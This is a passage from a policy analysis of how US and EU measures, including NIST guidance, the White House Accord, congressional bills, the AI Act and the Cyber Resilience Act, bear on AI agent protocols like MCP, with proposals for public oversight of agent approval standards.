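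The guidance covers the kind of incident that AISI and Anthropic had in 2026. It builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, not on agent protocols. NIST, NSA and CISA write that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. A company that follows these practices would still need a way for outsiders to report harm, and a shared format for those reports would be a natural project for a foundation.

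The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the six, are also platinum members of the AAIF.

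The effect on agent protocols depends on how specific the minimum standards are. If they require companies to log agents' actions or test approval steps, auditors will need something to check against, and a foundation's conformance test could provide it. If the standards cover only committees and reporting lines, they will hardly affect MCP.

The standards could also become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Smaller companies might then have to follow rules written with the six largest in mind. At the signing, however, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

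Congress has three main proposals on frontier AI, none of them law. As described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
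- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

These proposals concern models and their developers, not the protocols that connect agents to tools. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could still help agent standards considerably. In a lawsuit over a deleted database, both the developer and the database's owner would want proof of who approved the deletion. That would give both a reason to support a trustworthy record of approvals, even if their companies had resisted one before.

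### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains binding rules on oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can supervise them, override their output and stop them with a button or similar control. Article 12 requires automatic logs. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that books meetings would not.

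Gamba and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't use the term "agentic systems". It still covers many agents, because its definition of an AI system includes software that works with some autonomy and makes decisions that affect its surroundings. But its rules treat the system as a product with an identifiable maker. They don't specify how to carry an approval from one company's agent to another's, the step at which the online shop in the earlier example lost control of a deletion.

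Harmonised standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, supply the details. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. A company can comply in another way, but it must then show that its method works. Following MCP gives no such presumption, though it could do so indirectly if a harmonised standard referred to MCP.

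The standards are late. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025, and Gamba and colleagues now expect the ones for agents in 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delays give the AAIF's working group on regulation, whose tasks include mapping agent work to the Act, some time to influence how companies interpret the Act.

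EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage public-interest groups to take part in this process, and the EU helps fund groups such as ANEC, which represents consumers. These groups can join the committees and comment on drafts, but national standards bodies hold the votes. Companies are also heavily represented.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, is unusual in regulating foundations directly. It covers them as "open-source software stewards", meaning organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation probably qualifies as a steward of MCP's official software kits. The Act wouldn't apply in the same way to MCP's specification, because it is a text rather than a product.

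From 11 December 2027 a steward must:

- write down and follow a cybersecurity policy, including how it handles vulnerabilities
- cooperate with regulators who ask about risks in the software
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in development.

Regulators can't fine stewards for breaking these rules. Lawmakers wanted to avoid driving nonprofits and volunteers out of open source, but the exemption also means that a foundation with hundreds of corporate members faces lighter penalties than a small software company.

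The Act is much stricter with manufacturers, whom regulators can fine up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Their products must have secure default settings and record relevant internal activity, such as access to data. A company that sells a desktop agent application in the EU would normally be a manufacturer. In the dispute over MCP's local servers, the law would therefore place most of the responsibility on the application's developer, as Anthropic did, but regulators could fine a developer that did nothing.

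SPDX also benefits from this law, because manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a "commonly used and machine-readable format". The Commission may specify the format later. The Act covers security but does not address whether an agent asks for permission before acting.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Relies on foundation work? | Sets its own safety requirement? | Do users or public-interest groups have a say? |
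|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's identity project | Yes, it is considering MCP and SPIFFE | No, it will produce guidance | They can comment |
| US incident practices | No, they build on NIST guidance | Yes, but voluntary | Companies should contact those affected |
| White House Accord | No link announced | Yes, but voluntary | No role announced |
| Bills in Congress | No, they focus on models | Yes, in two of the three | The SAFE AI Act could help injured people sue |
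| AI Act | Only if a harmonised standard refers to it | Yes, for high-risk systems | Funded groups join committees without a vote |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, it regulates software that foundations host | Yes, for security | No role in a steward's decisions |

None of these measures sets binding rules for what an agent protocol contains. NIST works most closely with the protocols but can't impose requirements on them, while the AI Act's oversight duties apply to finished products.

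### Law that arrives too late

Gamba and colleagues argue that the EU's standards will come "downstream" of MCP and have to work within what its designers have already decided. The timing supports their argument. MCP has recommended human approval since 2024 without requiring it, and the EU's first duties for high-risk AI will apply three years after MCP's release.

How much this matters depends on the safeguard. A late law can still require the maker of a hiring agent to add a stop button, because the maker can do that alone, whatever MCP contains. Adding proof of approval to every request would be much harder, since thousands of servers would have to be updated to read it. Governments should therefore act soonest on identity and approval records, which require agreement between parties that don't know each other.

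A law that arrives late can also fail to achieve its purpose. Automated investment advisers met formal requirements while keeping their discretion through default settings. Similarly, a company could comply with a law requiring user approval by adding a prompt that most users soon switch off.

### Law that locks in the incumbents

The opposite risk is that a government makes an existing specification compulsory, as the EU did with phone chargers. An industry consortium wrote the USB-C specification, the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as a formal standard, and an EU directive then required it on phones sold from 28 December 2024. Consumers can now share chargers, and Apple had to give up its own connector on phones sold in the EU. But a company that invents a better connector can't switch to it until the European Commission updates the rules.

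A law that required MCP would also let two lead maintainers, whom nobody can vote out, change what the law required in practice. Fixing one version in the law would prevent this, but that version would soon be out of date. Sponsors would gain a protected market for products they already sell.

Ignoring MCP would also be risky. Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to accept that de facto standards can come from outside formal bodies, because a government that relies only on the traditional process may produce standards that nobody uses. The OSI networking protocols, for example, came from formal standards bodies, but most networks adopted TCP/IP instead.

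The SBOM guidance suggests a compromise between the two. A government could set minimum fields for an approval record, such as the agent, the person it acts for, the approver, the exact action and an expiry time. Any format with those fields would comply, whether it came from MCP, TRACE or a rival, so no single foundation would control the legal requirement. Companies would need to translate between formats, but the shared fields would make that fairly easy.

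### Four remedies

Reforms at several points in the process could give the public more influence over agent standards. Gamba and colleagues, for example, want public standing and a right of appeal at the AAIF.

If the AAIF added two seats for users and public-interest groups to a board of nine, the platinum companies would still hold 8 of 11. The board doesn't decide what goes into MCP, so a seat among the core maintainers would be more useful to someone promoting an approval rule, though either lead maintainer could still veto the rule. Public members would at least see proposals early and could record their objections.

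A right to challenge decisions would be useful even to a group that always loses the vote. The IETF already allows appeals, which can go as far as the Internet Architecture Board. In the EU, a national government or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. Appeals at the AAIF would need reviewers who come from outside the platinum companies and can send a decision back. They would also need a deadline, or a competitor could use them to delay a security fix. People harmed by an agent should be able to appeal too, even if they have never used an agent themselves.

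State funding can help cover the cost of taking part, as the EU's support for ANEC does. In the US, a grant could pay a safety researcher for the 14 months or more it takes to become an MCP core maintainer. That might cost about as much as a gold membership, but it would put the researcher where the technical decisions happen. The last promotion is still by invitation, so the researcher might gain experience but no vote. Government funders also have their own interests. NIST aims to secure US dominance, which might make participants from other countries suspicious of anyone it paid.

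Buyers can set purchasing conditions without the AAIF's permission. A health ministry could buy only agents that wait for approval before deleting patient records, pass an independent test and keep logs the supplier can't alter. A government can also set such requirements for its own systems, as the federal HTTPS mandate shows. But a new administration can drop these requirements, as the withdrawn SBOM memo shows, and the requirements reach other customers only if suppliers sell everyone the same product. Agencies also need to check that staff leave the safeguard on, as the OSI mandate showed.

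Buyers will think first of protecting themselves. If their contracts also required a public channel for reporting harm, with an identifier that anyone could quote, buyers would create demand for the oversight function that the AAIF's sponsors have least reason to build.
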